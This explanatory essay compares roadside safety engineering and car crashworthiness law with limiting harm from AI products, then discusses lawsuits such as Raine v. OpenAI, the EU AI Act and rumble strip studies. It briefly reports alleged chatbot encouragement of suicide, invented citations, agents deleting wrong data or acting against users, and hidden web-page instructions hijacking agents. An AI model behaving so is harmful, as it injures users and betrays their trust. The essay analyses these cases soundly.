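# The Forgiving Roadside as a Model for Limiting Harm from AI Products

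## How highway engineers stopped blaming the driver

A forgiving roadside gives a driver who has left the road a chance to recover, or to crash without serious injury. Highway engineers in the United States developed the idea in the 1960s. It covers details such as how steeply a ditch slopes, how far trees stand from traffic, and whether a signpost breaks off at the base when a car hits it. Before the 1960s, engineers paid little attention to these details because they blamed drivers for running off the road.

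Makers of AI products face a similar choice. People make mistakes when they use chatbots or hand work to AI agents, which can take actions such as running commands or sending messages on a user's behalf. A maker can treat those mistakes as the user's problem, or can expect them and build the product so that they do little damage.

### The nut behind the wheel

Ross, an engineer at the Texas Transportation Institute, writes in the review *Evolution of Roadside Safety* that almost all the progress in roadside safety came after 1960. Until then, the usual explanation for a run-off-road crash was "the nut behind the wheel", a pun on "nut" as a loose part and as a fool. Engineers now use the more neutral word "encroachment" for any event in which a vehicle leaves its travel lane and enters the roadside or the median.

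Engineers who thought the driver was at fault had little reason to change the road, and Ross traces the roadside design of the period to that belief. Signs and street lights stood on rigid posts. Guardrails had blunt, exposed ends. Ditches were too abrupt for a car to cross, and the ends of drainage culverts had no safety treatment.

*Roadside Hazards* (Blatnik and Prisk, 1968) described what this equipment did to cars. John Blatnik was a Minnesota congressman who led an inquiry into the subject, and Charles Prisk was the federal highway engineer who advised it. An exposed guardrail end could shear through a car and spear the people inside. Cars snagged beneath rails that were too high and went over rails that were too low. Highway departments put some guardrails around signposts and light poles only to protect the posts and poles, which cars kept knocking down.

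Car companies, like road builders, blamed drivers. *Portraits in Oversight* (2022), the Levin Center's history of congressional investigations, reports that the companies had long attributed accidents to drivers and road conditions rather than cars, and that state governments had accepted this. The Federal Highway Administration adds, in its account of the period, that the industry supported safer roads and better drivers while building faster and more powerful cars, because it believed that safety did not sell.

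### From a test track to a design manual

In 1960 K. A. Stonex of the General Motors Proving Ground, the company's private test track, made the case for changing the roadside in a paper titled "Roadside Design for Safety". *Strategies for Improving Roadside Safety* (Opiela and McGinnis, 1998) treats that paper as the start of the modern effort. Stonex listed common hazards, including blunt guardrail ends, rigid posts, trees, steep side slopes and unsafe ditches. He proposed remedies that the states later developed: burying guardrail ends, mounting signs on supports that break away, removing needless obstacles and flattening slopes. An early summary from the Transportation Research Board gives his preferred slope as 6:1 or flatter, which means at least six feet of run for each foot of drop. A careful builder could achieve this at no extra cost in flat country, but had to buy more land in rolling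 country.

General Motors, Stonex's employer, ran 75 miles of test road. Blatnik reports that its drivers left the pavement out of control about once in every 250,000 miles, despite good conditions and their best efforts. If professionals ran off a test track at a steady rate, urging the public to drive carefully was not going to stop them from running off the road. The company looked at what its cars had hit, found that many of the obstacles were unnecessary, and removed them. Louis Lundstrom, one of its safety directors, told Congress that the resulting accident record was 25 times better than on public highways.

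That figure is weak evidence for roadsides in particular, because comparing a test track with public highways does not isolate the effect of the roadside. A later review of the same track, *Half A Century And A Billion Kilometres Safely* (1978), put its accident rate at about a fifth of the public rate and its fatality rate at about a seventh, and credited trained drivers, well-kept vehicles and planned driving schedules as well as the road and roadside. General Motors also had a commercial reason to favor a theory of safety that did not require changes to the car. That motive is only inferred, however, and later inspections of public roads found the same hazards that Stonex had named.

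Car design came under scrutiny in 1965, when the Senate opened hearings on the federal role in traffic safety and the consumer advocate Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which attacked car makers for selling dangerous designs and blaming drivers for the results. On 9 September 1966 President Johnson signed two laws. The National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Act required minimum safety standards for vehicles. The Highway Safety Act gave the federal government a leading role in state safety programmes, though Ross calls it ineffective because it came without funding. Congress did not set aside part of the Highway Trust Fund for safety improvements, including the removal of roadside hazards, until 1973.

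Meanwhile, in the summer of 1966, a committee of the American Association of State Highway Officials (AASHO) toured ten states to see where accidents were happening. It published its findings in February 1967 as *Highway Design and Operational Practices Related to Highway Safety*, known as the Yellow Book. The report explained how to remove or soften roadside hazards and recommended a recovery area 30 feet wide, the first version of what engineers now call the clear zone.

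Congress publicized the subject three months later, when Blatnik's subcommittee held hearings from 23 May to 20 July 1967 under the title *Highway safety, design and operations, roadside hazards* (1967). The opening witness was Joe Linko, a television repairman from the Bronx who had noticed two heavy posts right beside an expressway and telephoned the highway engineers to warn them. When nothing happened, he took thousands of photographs of similar hazards. Prisk then reported that he had found hazards on all nine of the newly opened Interstate projects he had inspected that spring, each in a different state. Only three of the states routinely buried the approach ends of their guardrails, and only one project had breakaway sign supports, on minor signs. Blatnik noted that a breakaway base for a light or sign pole cost pennies more than a rigid one.

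Blatnik rejected the old explanation that the driver was to blame. Highway deaths had risen 40 percent in six years, to 53,000 in 1966, while the number of vehicles had grown 24 percent and the miles driven 28 percent. A driver might leave the road because he was drunk, because a bee had stung him, or because another car had forced him off. "Why or how he left the road is not the issue", Blatnik wrote, because the road builder's duty was the same in every case. This separates the question of who was at fault from the question of what the car should meet when it leaves the pavement, without excusing the drunk driver.

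Turner and Blatnik disagreed about why the hazards were there. Turner, the federal Director of Public Roads, testified in *Statement by F. C. Turner* that designers seven or eight years earlier had not foreseen how often drivers would run off the new roads. Many of the obstacles were themselves safety features: big signs that drivers could read at speed, lights, and bridges that replaced dangerous crossings. Blatnik answered that engineers had known for years not to put rigid objects beside a road. Prisk had said in 1950 that any state could cut its accident rate by a quarter without learning anything new. Prisk's inspection supports Blatnik, at least for the newest roads, although Turner had a fair point that roads are built years after they are designed.

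Turner's agency then pressed the states to follow the Yellow Book. In May 1967 he wrote to every state highway department endorsing it, and his regional staff checked pending plans against it so strictly that contractors complained he was stopping the building programme. From 1 December 1967 the Department of Transportation banned rigid sign supports and light poles on new federally aided construction.

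Later changes were slower and more technical. In 1977 the association, by then renamed AASHTO, published its *Guide for Selecting, Locating, and Designing Traffic Barriers*, which set out when a barrier was justified, which kinds were available and how to compare their costs and benefits. It also replaced the single clear-zone width with one that varied with speed, slope, traffic and curvature. The *Roadside Design Guide* of 1989 took over this material and added drainage, sign supports, work zones and economics. Ross acknowledges that the clear-zone criteria rested on limited data and the collective judgement of engineers, and that little was known about how much safety a given width provides.

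### Keep them on the road, then give them room

The forgiving roadside is one part of a ranked set of aims that Opiela and McGinnis set out for a national strategic plan. The first aim is to keep vehicles on the road. The second is to give a vehicle that leaves the road room to stop or steer back without overturning or hitting anything. The last resort is to make the crash less severe, with energy-absorbing hardware, seat belts, stronger vehicles and quicker emergency care.

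A similar ranking applies to each object beside the road. A federal memorandum of August 1966, which Turner described to the subcommittee, told designers to eliminate every unnecessary post and structure from their plans. They were to put the necessary ones where cars would not reach them, if possible. They were to protect the motorist with measures such as guardrail or special grading only when they could neither eliminate an object nor place it out of reach.

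Shielding comes last because a barrier is itself something to hit. Prisk called guardrail a roadside hazard, and on the Interstates, vehicles that ran off the road struck it more often than anything else. He wanted it only where leaving the road would cause a worse crash than hitting the rail. One photograph from the hearings shows several hundred feet of guardrail along the outside of a curve at an exit. The ground behind it was level and clear, so an out-of-control car could have run out safely there without the rail.

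### What happened to the death rate

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) report *Rural/Urban Traffic Fatalities* (2026) counts 39,254 American road deaths in 2024, the latest year with detailed data. Of these, 18,348, or 47 percent, were in roadway departures. Two newer NHTSA estimates continue a decline that began in 2022. *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic* (2026) has deaths down about 6.7 percent in 2025, and *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* (2026), a press release of 10 November, puts deaths in the first half of 2026 at 16,750. The risk of death per mile driven is less than a quarter of what it was in 1965.

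| Period | Deaths per 100 million vehicle miles | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 5 | Ross |
| 1992 | 1.8 | Ross |
| 2024 | 1.19 | NHTSA |
| 2025 (estimate) | 1.10 | NHTSA |
| January to June 2026 (estimate) | 1.02 | NHTSA |

The fall is smaller when measured against population. Ross gives 25 deaths per 100,000 people in 1965 and 15.4 in 1992, and Americans also began driving much more over that period.

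The 47 percent figure covers any crash in which a vehicle crosses an edge line or a centre line, so it includes head-on collisions between cars that never reached the roadside. Ross's figure for the early 1990s, about 30 percent, covers only crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road. The difference between the two figures is therefore not evidence of a rising trend.

Ross has no doubt that better roadsides helped to lower the death rate, but he does not say by how much, and Opiela and McGinnis credit "efforts on many fronts". Cars changed under the 1966 vehicle standards. Seat belts came into general use, and about nine in ten front-seat occupants now wear them, while roughly half of the vehicle occupants who die were not wearing one. The Interstates eliminated crossroads and most head-on conflicts, and by 1967 their fatality rate was already less than a third of that on older highways,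 even though their roadsides were poor. Other factors can still move the national rate considerably. It rose from 1.11 in 2019 to 1.34 in 2020, too quickly for changes in roadsides to explain, and has since come back down.

### User error with AI products

On the road, the mistake at issue is easy to picture. With AI products it takes several forms, which four invented cases illustrate.

A bookkeeper means to tell an agent to delete the 2024 draft invoices but types 2025 by accident, and the agent deletes the current year's drafts. This is a slip, meaning she knew what she wanted but made an error in carrying it out.

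A tenant asks a chatbot how long he has to contest an eviction notice. The answer is fluent but wrong. He makes the mistake of trusting it without checking, and he misses the deadline.

The owner of a small firm wants an agent to file receipts. It needs only one folder, but she gives it access to all her files and her email because that takes a single click. Months later she tells it to clear out everything old, and with that access it can erase the firm's records.

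In the last case, a man who has barely slept since his wife's death talks to a chatbot through the night. He asks it to help him write a resignation letter, which he sends before morning. In an ordinary week he would have waited. The product does what he asks while his judgement is poor.

These cases are user error because none of these people means to harm anyone. Misuse, by contrast, depends on the product's stated terms or purpose. The grieving man may or may not be outside the terms of service, but he needs the same protection either way. Deliberate attackers, such as someone who hides instructions on a web page to hijack a visiting AI agent or coaxes a model into helping with a fraud, will look for the gap in any safeguard and return to it. Highway engineers can use averages and typical angles to plan for cars leaving the road because drifting drivers don't search for gaps in the guardrail,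 but those methods are poorly suited to deliberate attacks.

An agent can also go wrong by itself. If the bookkeeper types the right year and the agent deletes the wrong folder anyway, the fault is more like a blown tyre than a careless driver. The distinction matters for prevention, because a warning to check the date would help prevent her mistake but not the agent's. It matters less once the folder is gone, because being able to restore it reduces the loss whoever caused it, just as a flat verge protects both a drowsy driver and one whose tyre has blown. The two kinds of failure often combine, and an agent's mistake does more damage when its user has given it unrestricted access.

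### Nader's argument, applied to AI

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply Nader's argument against the car makers to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. The title adapts his, and AUC (area under the curve) is a common score for a model's accuracy. As they read Nader, the industry presented crashes as isolated acts of recklessness, and he showed that responsibility was spread across society, including the car makers. They think AI companies are repeating the industry's error when they concentrate on what they can isolate and measure, such as benchmark scores.

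Kroll and colleagues argue chiefly that reliable components do not make a safe system. Accidents can happen even when every part meets its specification, because the parts can interact dangerously with each other and with the people around them. Their clearest example is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing argued to regulators that one of the plane's new subsystems had already performed well on a military tanker. But the subsystem worked differently in the airliner, pilots did not know about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. They see the same reasoning when AI firms leave safety to filters and guard models, or treat a good benchmark result as proof that a product is safe to use.

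The 1967 hearings contain road examples of this, although the connection is an inference that Kroll and colleagues do not draw. A guardrail that ended at a bridge abutment could hold a car and still guide it straight into the concrete. No test of the rail alone would have revealed the problem.

The road record also limits the argument. Breakaway posts and crash cushions are components, and Ross credits both with major safety benefits. Kroll and colleagues do not dismiss such technical work, but their method cannot measure its value. They reason from famous disasters without comparing them with organisations that had the same rushed schedules and bad incentives but no accident. Most of the people in their cases are also trained staff, such as pilots and reactor operators, who have procedures to follow and colleagues nearby, unlike someone using a chatbot at home.

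Kroll and colleagues make a stronger argument about blame. They argue that designers often leave the hardest decisions to operators or users, then attribute bad outcomes to misuse. If a medical chatbot recommends a drug that the patient must not take, the nurse assigned to check its output gets blamed for missing the error. They call this position a "moral crumple zone", researcher Madeleine Elish's term for a person who absorbs responsibility for a failure that he or she had little power to prevent. The habit is older than both computers and the highway engineers' pun. Factory owners and machine builders once blamed injuries on careless workers too, and Kroll and colleagues quote a 1915 proposal to build machines so that a worker could not continue the job until he had done whatever safety required.

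## Who answers for a user's mistake

Blatnik thought a road builder owed the same duty to every driver who left the pavement, whatever the cause. In the same years, American judges were deciding whether a car maker owed a similar duty. An injured driver could already sue if a defect, such as a collapsed wheel, had caused the crash. Cases were harder when the car had not caused the crash but had made the injuries worse. Most courts came to hold manufacturers liable for the extra injury, under a rule called the crashworthiness doctrine. Families suing AI companies over chatbots now face many of the arguments that car makers once used.

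### Two crashes in Chevrolets

Roy Evans was crossing an intersection in a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon when another car struck it from the left. The side of the wagon collapsed on him, and he died. General Motors had built the wagon on an X-shaped frame with no steel rails along the sides. Evans's widow sued, arguing that the company could foresee broadside collisions and that side rails would have protected her husband better.

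The plaintiff in *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* lost by two votes to one. Judge Knoch (1966) held that the "intended purpose" of a car did not include collisions, even though its maker could foresee them. He added that General Motors also knew people sometimes drove into water, but nobody thought it had to fit cars with pontoons. In his view, any requirement that cars be safe to crash in should come from the legislature.

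Judge Kiley dissented. More than 45,000 Americans were dying on the roads each year, and he thought a manufacturer should give buyers reasonable protection against accidents it could expect. In his view, a driver's negligence might bear on what caused the injury, but it did not remove the manufacturer's duty. Kiley also noted that General Motors had advertised side rails on its 1959 Oldsmobile as "added protection" against side impacts, so the company evidently knew how to build them.

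Erling Larsen's case had the opposite outcome. In February 1964 he was driving a Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. Larsen claimed that a better steering assembly would have reduced or prevented his injuries, though he did not claim that the design had caused the collision. General Motors answered that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer to occupy during a crash.

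In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation*, Judge Gibson (1968) called it "much too narrow and unrealistic" to claim that crashes are no part of a car's use. People buy cars to drive on public roads, where some cars will crash. Gibson cited an estimate that between a quarter and two thirds of all cars are at some point in an accident that injures or kills someone. "Collisions with or without fault of the user are clearly foreseeable", he wrote, so the manufacturer had to take reasonable care to limit the injuries they caused.

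Gibson also limited the manufacturer's duty. A manufacturer did not have to build an accident-proof or fool-proof car, "or even one that floats on water", which answered Knoch's example of pontoons. It was not an insurer and had to do only what was reasonable given the engineering of the day. The court did not find the Corvair defective, but sent the case back so that Larsen could try to prove it was.

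For several years courts had to choose between *Larsen* and *Evans*. Haase's *Automobile Crashworthiness* describes the confusion in Maryland. A federal judge predicted in 1972 that the state would follow *Larsen*, but a state appeals court then expressly rejected it. Maryland's highest court later accepted the *Larsen* doctrine for negligence claims. The court that had decided *Evans* overruled it in 1977.

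A judge who accepted *Larsen* could still find for the manufacturer. In 1974 the federal Fourth Circuit set out both rules in a case about a Volkswagen microbus, whose passengers sat at the very front with little metal ahead of them. The court ruled for Volkswagen, reasoning that the layout provided cargo space at a low price and that any buyer could see where the seats were. The judges thought it unfair to compare the bus with an ordinary saloon car, which was built for a different purpose.

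### Dividing the damage

Under *Larsen*, a manufacturer pays only for the injury that its design added. Suppose a driver looks down at the radio, hits a pole and suffers $500,000 worth of injuries, but a sound steering column would have limited them to $100,000. The manufacturer's share starts from the $400,000 difference. The other $100,000 comes from the crash itself, which the driver caused.

Courts have disagreed about whether the driver's carelessness should also reduce the $400,000. Some have held that it should not, because the doctrine exists to protect people in crashes and careless driving is a normal cause of crashes. Others have held that a jury should weigh everyone's conduct. If the jury put 30 percent of the fault on the driver, the manufacturer would owe $280,000.

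Florida has tried both approaches. In *D'Amario v. Ford* (2001), a passenger was badly burned after a drunk friend drove into a tree. The state's supreme court held that juries in such cases should generally not consider the fault that caused the first impact, which is very close to Blatnik's view of the drunk driver. In 2011 the legislature reversed the rule and told juries to consider the fault of everyone who had contributed to the accident.

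California had settled on shared fault much earlier, in *Daly v. General Motors* (1978). Kirk Daly's car hit a metal fence on a Los Angeles freeway, a door came open, and he was thrown out and killed. His family blamed the door latch. The defence pointed to evidence that he had been drinking and had not used his shoulder harness or locked the door. The court decided that a victim's own fault could reduce an award, but not eliminate it, even in a claim over a defective product.

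A careless driver is not always held responsible for injuries in a crash. In a New Mexico case over a van crash, published on NMOneSource, the defendants had the jury decide whether the driver's negligence had contributed to a passenger's injuries. The jury decided it had not and found against both defendants, who appealed.

The harm caused by a car's design is hardest to separate from the harm the crash would have caused anyway when the injury has no obvious parts. An engineer can often estimate what a steering column did to a driver's skull. But when someone has died, a court has to decide whether he would have lived in a better-designed car, and courts have disagreed over which side has the burden of proof.

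### Is a chatbot a product?

American law holds the maker of a defective product strictly liable, meaning that the victim does not have to prove carelessness. The Corvair was clearly a product, but it is unsettled whether software is. Courts have typically treated software as a service, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), a Minnesota law journal article, and it is unclear whether they will extend strict liability to language models. A negligence claim, which was the basis for *Larsen*, does not depend in the same way on whether software is a product.

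The best-known ruling so far is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, issued by a federal trial court in Florida on 21 May 2025. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son died by suicide after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI, an app that imitates people the user chooses. She alleged that he had become addicted to the app. The company asked the judge to dismiss the case.

The judge let most of the lawsuit go forward. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, ideas and expressions are not usually products, so a claim about what a character said would be difficult to bring under product law. But Garcia also complained that the app gave characters human mannerisms, did not confirm users' ages, did not let users exclude indecent content and had no way to report problems. The judge treated the app as a product to the extent that the alleged defects lay in these design choices, because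 she reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of them.

She also allowed claims against Google, as the alleged supplier of a component, and declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. A judge at that stage assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish that the app was defective or had caused the death. In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, and no jury decided the claims.

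The line between design and content is harder to draw for a chatbot than for a car. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. A model's tendency to agree with its user is also a design choice if the company trained it that way, but the user sees only the words it produces. In a dispute over nearly any reply, the company can argue that the complaint is about speech, and the plaintiff can argue that the reply resulted from training.

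### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of using ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, which their lawyers at Edelson PC filed later, they allege that ChatGPT became their son's confidant, encouraged his suicidal thinking and gave him information he used. No court has ruled on whether those allegations are true.

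The complaint uses California's two tests for a defective design. A product fails the first if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. It fails the second if the dangers of the design outweigh its benefits. The Raines say GPT-4o, the model their son used, fails both.

On foreseeability, they argue that OpenAI had every reason to expect teenagers in distress to confide in a friendly, always available product that remembered what they told it. They quote a September 2025 interview in which Altman estimated that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked to ChatGPT about suicide and still died. His estimate suggests that the company knew such conversations were common, but it is a guess about how many people who die by suicide happen to be users, not evidence that the product harms them. Gibson used accident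 statistics in *Larsen* in the same way, to show foreseeability, although applying his reasoning to chatbots is an inference.

They also argue that OpenAI had a safer design available because it had already used one. According to the complaint, ChatGPT once refused outright to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI replaced that rule with an instruction to keep the conversation going. The company allegedly still ended conversations automatically when users asked for copyrighted material. Its monitoring system allegedly flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90 percent confidence, without triggering any intervention. These allegations serve the same purpose as the Oldsmobile advertisement in *Evans*, which is to suggest that the manufacturer already had a safer design.

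If the account is accurate, the chatbot could have refused. Refusing might not have been safer, though, since a teenager whom a chatbot turns away may go to his parents or to nobody. How chatbots should respond in a crisis is a separate question, and the evidence on it is still developing.

OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company, in its answer of 25 November 2025, said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. The company also said he had told ChatGPT of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) calls the death an unimaginable loss for the family and says the parents quoted selected parts of chats that needed more context. OpenAI gave the full transcripts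 to the court under seal.

OpenAI's other defence is misuse. In the filing, which Futurism quotes, the company attributes the harm "in whole or in part" to Adam's misuse and unauthorised use of ChatGPT. It also says he broke its terms of service. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, replied in a statement that OpenAI was accusing Adam of breaking its terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

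In California, misuse defeats a product claim "in whole" only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. A teenager talking to a chatbot about suicide does not fit that description well, even if the terms of service prohibit it. The "in part" defence is more realistic. Under *Daly*, a jury could find ChatGPT defective and still reduce the award for Adam's share of the fault, though courts generally judge a minor's conduct by what they would expect of someone that age.

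The 100 referrals and the 377 flagged messages can both be accurate, because a chatbot could give a helpline number many times and continue a harmful conversation in between. The transcripts therefore matter more than either total. If a court follows the logic of *Larsen*, OpenAI's evidence about Adam's earlier history also has a limited role. It concerns how the crisis began, and the parents would still be entitled to ask whether the product had made it worse.

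The comparison with cars helps the parents least on causation. An engineer can crash a second Corvair with a different steering column and measure what happens to the dummy, but nobody can rerun Adam Raine's last months with a different chatbot. Courts have also traditionally treated suicide as a separate act that breaks the chain of responsibility, with exceptions that vary by state. According to the Minnesota article, negligence and wrongful-death claims of this kind will probably depend on causation and the facts of each case.

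### Where the suits stand

The Raine case has not produced a verdict. On 3 February 2026 the Superior Court of California, in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026), joined it with 11 other suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. OpenAI supported joining the suits and the Raines opposed it. The order paused all the suits until a judge took charge of the group. In October Tech Justice Law (2026), an advocacy group that represents several of the plaintiffs, announced three new suits that it expected to join the others, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old in Lebanon. On 1 December KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom* described the families as still learning whether the law could hold the company responsible.

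A related case in federal court concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The plaintiffs allege that ChatGPT played a role. In April, Judge Richard Seeborg refused to dismiss or pause the case in favour of the state proceedings, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). His ruling addressed the overlap between the federal and state cases and did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault.

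On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. The same outside lawyers worked on the complaints, and Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, found large identical passages in them. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public, and parents in particular, that its products were safe when they were not. Their examples include encouragement of suicide and violence, dangerous medical advice and bad tax advice. The states also complain about AI agents that act against their users' intentions, and Iowa has a separate count about how OpenAI tests them.

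Florida sued in June, and Texas has also sued, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*. The October suits are less than two months old, and none has been decided on the merits.

Suing over what a company said about safety avoids some of the difficulties in *Raine*. A state that alleges deception does not have to prove that a chatbot is a product, and a user's own mistakes are a weaker defense against a claim that the company misled him. But the remedy may address the advertising more than the design. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that no system can be perfect and that it has built protections for teenagers that many competitors lack, including parental controls and reminders to take a break.

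### When the user answers: invented citations

Some of the new suits are about ordinary misplaced trust. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that wrong medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the lung arteries. He wants OpenAI to answer for his mistake in trusting ChatGPT. But judges hold lawyers fully responsible when they make the same kind of mistake in their own work.

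*Mata v. Avianca*, a New York case, made this widely known. A passenger sued the airline over a knee injury, and his lawyers filed a brief citing several court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked the chatbot whether a case was real, and it said yes. In June 2023 Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held lawyers responsible for the contents of the filings they sign. The lawyers had also stood by the invented decisions after the court raised doubts about whether they existed.

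There are good reasons to treat a lawyer differently from the pastor or a teenager. A lawyer is trained to recognise a doubtful citation and can look it up in a few minutes. A lawyer's mistake also harms other people, since the opposing side pays someone to search for cases that do not exist and the judge may rely on them.

Fines do not appear to have stopped the practice. By early November 2025, the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had recorded more than 500 court decisions about invented material in his public database. He said he was finding two or three a day, up from about two a week before that spring. In *Johnson v. Dunn*, a July 2025 decision in Alabama, Judge Anna Manasco concluded that fines and public embarrassment were not working. She removed three lawyers from the case and referred them to the state bar.

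Charlotin's count cannot show whether sanctions deter anyone. Far more lawyers were using AI by late 2025, and judges and opponents had learned to check for invented cases, so the total could have risen even if each user had become more careful. Many of the filings also came from people representing themselves, who are unlikely to follow what happens to lawyers in other courts. The figures show that many errors still get through when punishment is the only safeguard.

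Fining the lawyer does not rule out changing the product. A legal research tool can check each citation against a database of real cases before it displays the answer, which would protect clients whether or not their lawyer is careful.

### Foreseeable misuse in European law

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 puts the idea behind *Larsen* into law. It defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. Companies that supply high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education, must assess the risks of that misuse as well as those of normal use. Knoch's argument from "intended purpose" would therefore fail under the Act.

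The Act also ranks the remedies. A supplier must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as technically feasible. It must then add controls for the remaining risks, and give the organisations using the system information and, where appropriate, training. The federal memorandum of 1966 set a similar order for highway designers, who were to eliminate a post before considering whether to shield it.

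These duties apply narrowly. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because people confide in it. Under the Act as passed, most of the high-risk rules were to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2028 for systems built into regulated products.

Compensation comes under a separate law, the new Product Liability Directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that go on sale after that date. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, which settles by statute the question that was left to one judge in *Garcia*. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider its reasonably foreseeable use. The directive's preamble extends this to misuse that is not unreasonable in the circumstances,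 and gives as examples a machine operator whose concentration lapses and the predictable behaviour of children.

The directive also helps victims prove their case. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume either one if the victim shows that it is likely. The company then has to rebut the presumption. As in California, a court can reduce an award for the victim's own fault, but it can also refuse the award altogether.

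However, the directive compensates individuals only for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. It would probably not help the bookkeeper who typed the wrong year or the owner whose agent erased her firm's records, because both lost business data. The tenant who missed his deadline and the widower who resigned in the night would have to seek compensation under national law, since the directive does not cover a lost tenancy or a lost salary.

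## Rumble strips, warnings and approval prompts

Highway engineers prefer to keep cars from leaving the road, and one way to do that is to alert the driver. A "Stay alert" sign warns everyone who passes, including the great majority who are driving well, whereas a rumble strip alerts only drivers whose tyres run over it. AI products have many warnings, and most are like the sign in that they appear whether or not the user is making a mistake.

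### How a rumble strip works

A rumble strip is a row of grooves or ridges in the pavement, usually on the shoulder just outside the lane or along the centre line. Most American highway agencies now cut the grooves with a milling machine. A driver who drifts onto them hears a loud drone and feels the car shake. The main study of rumble strips is *Guidance for the Design and Application of Shoulder and Centerline Rumble Strips* (2009), which Darren Torbic and colleagues wrote for the National Cooperative Highway Research Program. It points out that a strip alerts drivers but does not indicate what they should do. The driver still has to see where the car is heading and steer.

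Drivers notice a change from the car's ordinary noise, so engineers specify the increase in sound rather than the absolute level. An increase of 3 decibels is barely noticeable, and 10 decibels sounds about twice as loud. NCHRP recommends an increase of 10 to 15 decibels on roads without cyclists, such as freeways, and 6 to 12 where there are cyclists or houses nearby. According to research it cites, increases above 15 decibels startle people. These recommendations involve some guesswork, because nobody had done the basic research on how much noise it takes to rouse a drowsy or distracted driver. One earlier experiment found that the extra alertness faded very quickly, so a sleepy driver may soon drift again.

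Strips help only a driver who has drifted and can still steer. The researchers did not expect strips to prevent many crashes that begin with a burst tyre, a swerve around an obstacle or a heart attack. The Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) likewise says that, among run-off-road crashes, strips are most likely to reduce those in which a drowsy or inattentive driver drifts off the road.

### Measured effects on crashes

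For shoulder strips, the NCHRP team gathered crash records from about 810 miles of road with strips and 650 miles without, in Minnesota, Missouri and Pennsylvania. They checked the sites against video that the states had recorded while driving the roads, and found that only about half of Minnesota's recorded installation dates were right.

Comparing crashes before and after installation can mislead. Agencies often treat a road after a bad run of crashes, and the number would probably have fallen the next year anyway. The researchers therefore estimated how many crashes each road would have had without strips. They began with a formula fitted to untreated roads, which for two-lane roads was:

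expected crashes per mile per year = exp(a + b ln T + c H)

Here T is the average daily traffic, H is a score from 1 to 7 for how dangerous the roadside is, and a, b and c are numbers fitted to the data. They then used a method called empirical Bayes to combine this prediction with the road's own earlier crash record, and attributed the difference between the resulting estimate and the actual number of crashes to the strips. They also compared roads with and without strips directly, and pooled some of their results with earlier studies.

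The table gives the estimates of percentage crash reduction that NCHRP considered the best available, with standard errors in brackets. The shoulder-strip figures cover crashes in which a single vehicle ran off the road. The centre-line figures cover head-on crashes and sideswipes between vehicles travelling in opposite directions.

| Road | Strip | Reduction in all such crashes | Reduction in those causing death or injury |
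|---|---|---|---|
| Urban and rural freeways | Shoulder (rolled) | 18% (7) | 13% (12) |
| Rural freeways | Shoulder | 11% (6) | 16% (8) |
| Rural two-lane roads | Shoulder | 15% (7) | 29% (9) |
| Rural multilane divided highways | Shoulder | 22% | 51% |
| Urban two-lane roads | Centre line | 40% (17) | 64% (27) |
| Rural two-lane roads | Centre line | 30% (5) | 44% (6) |

The true effect probably lies within two standard errors of each estimate. By that measure, the evidence for centre-line strips on rural two-lane roads is strong, but the 13 percent figure for freeways is consistent with no effect. The figures for multilane divided highways are the weakest. They come from an earlier Minnesota study. At the NCHRP team's sites on these roads, run-off-road crashes rose by 40 percent after installation and injury crashes hardly changed.

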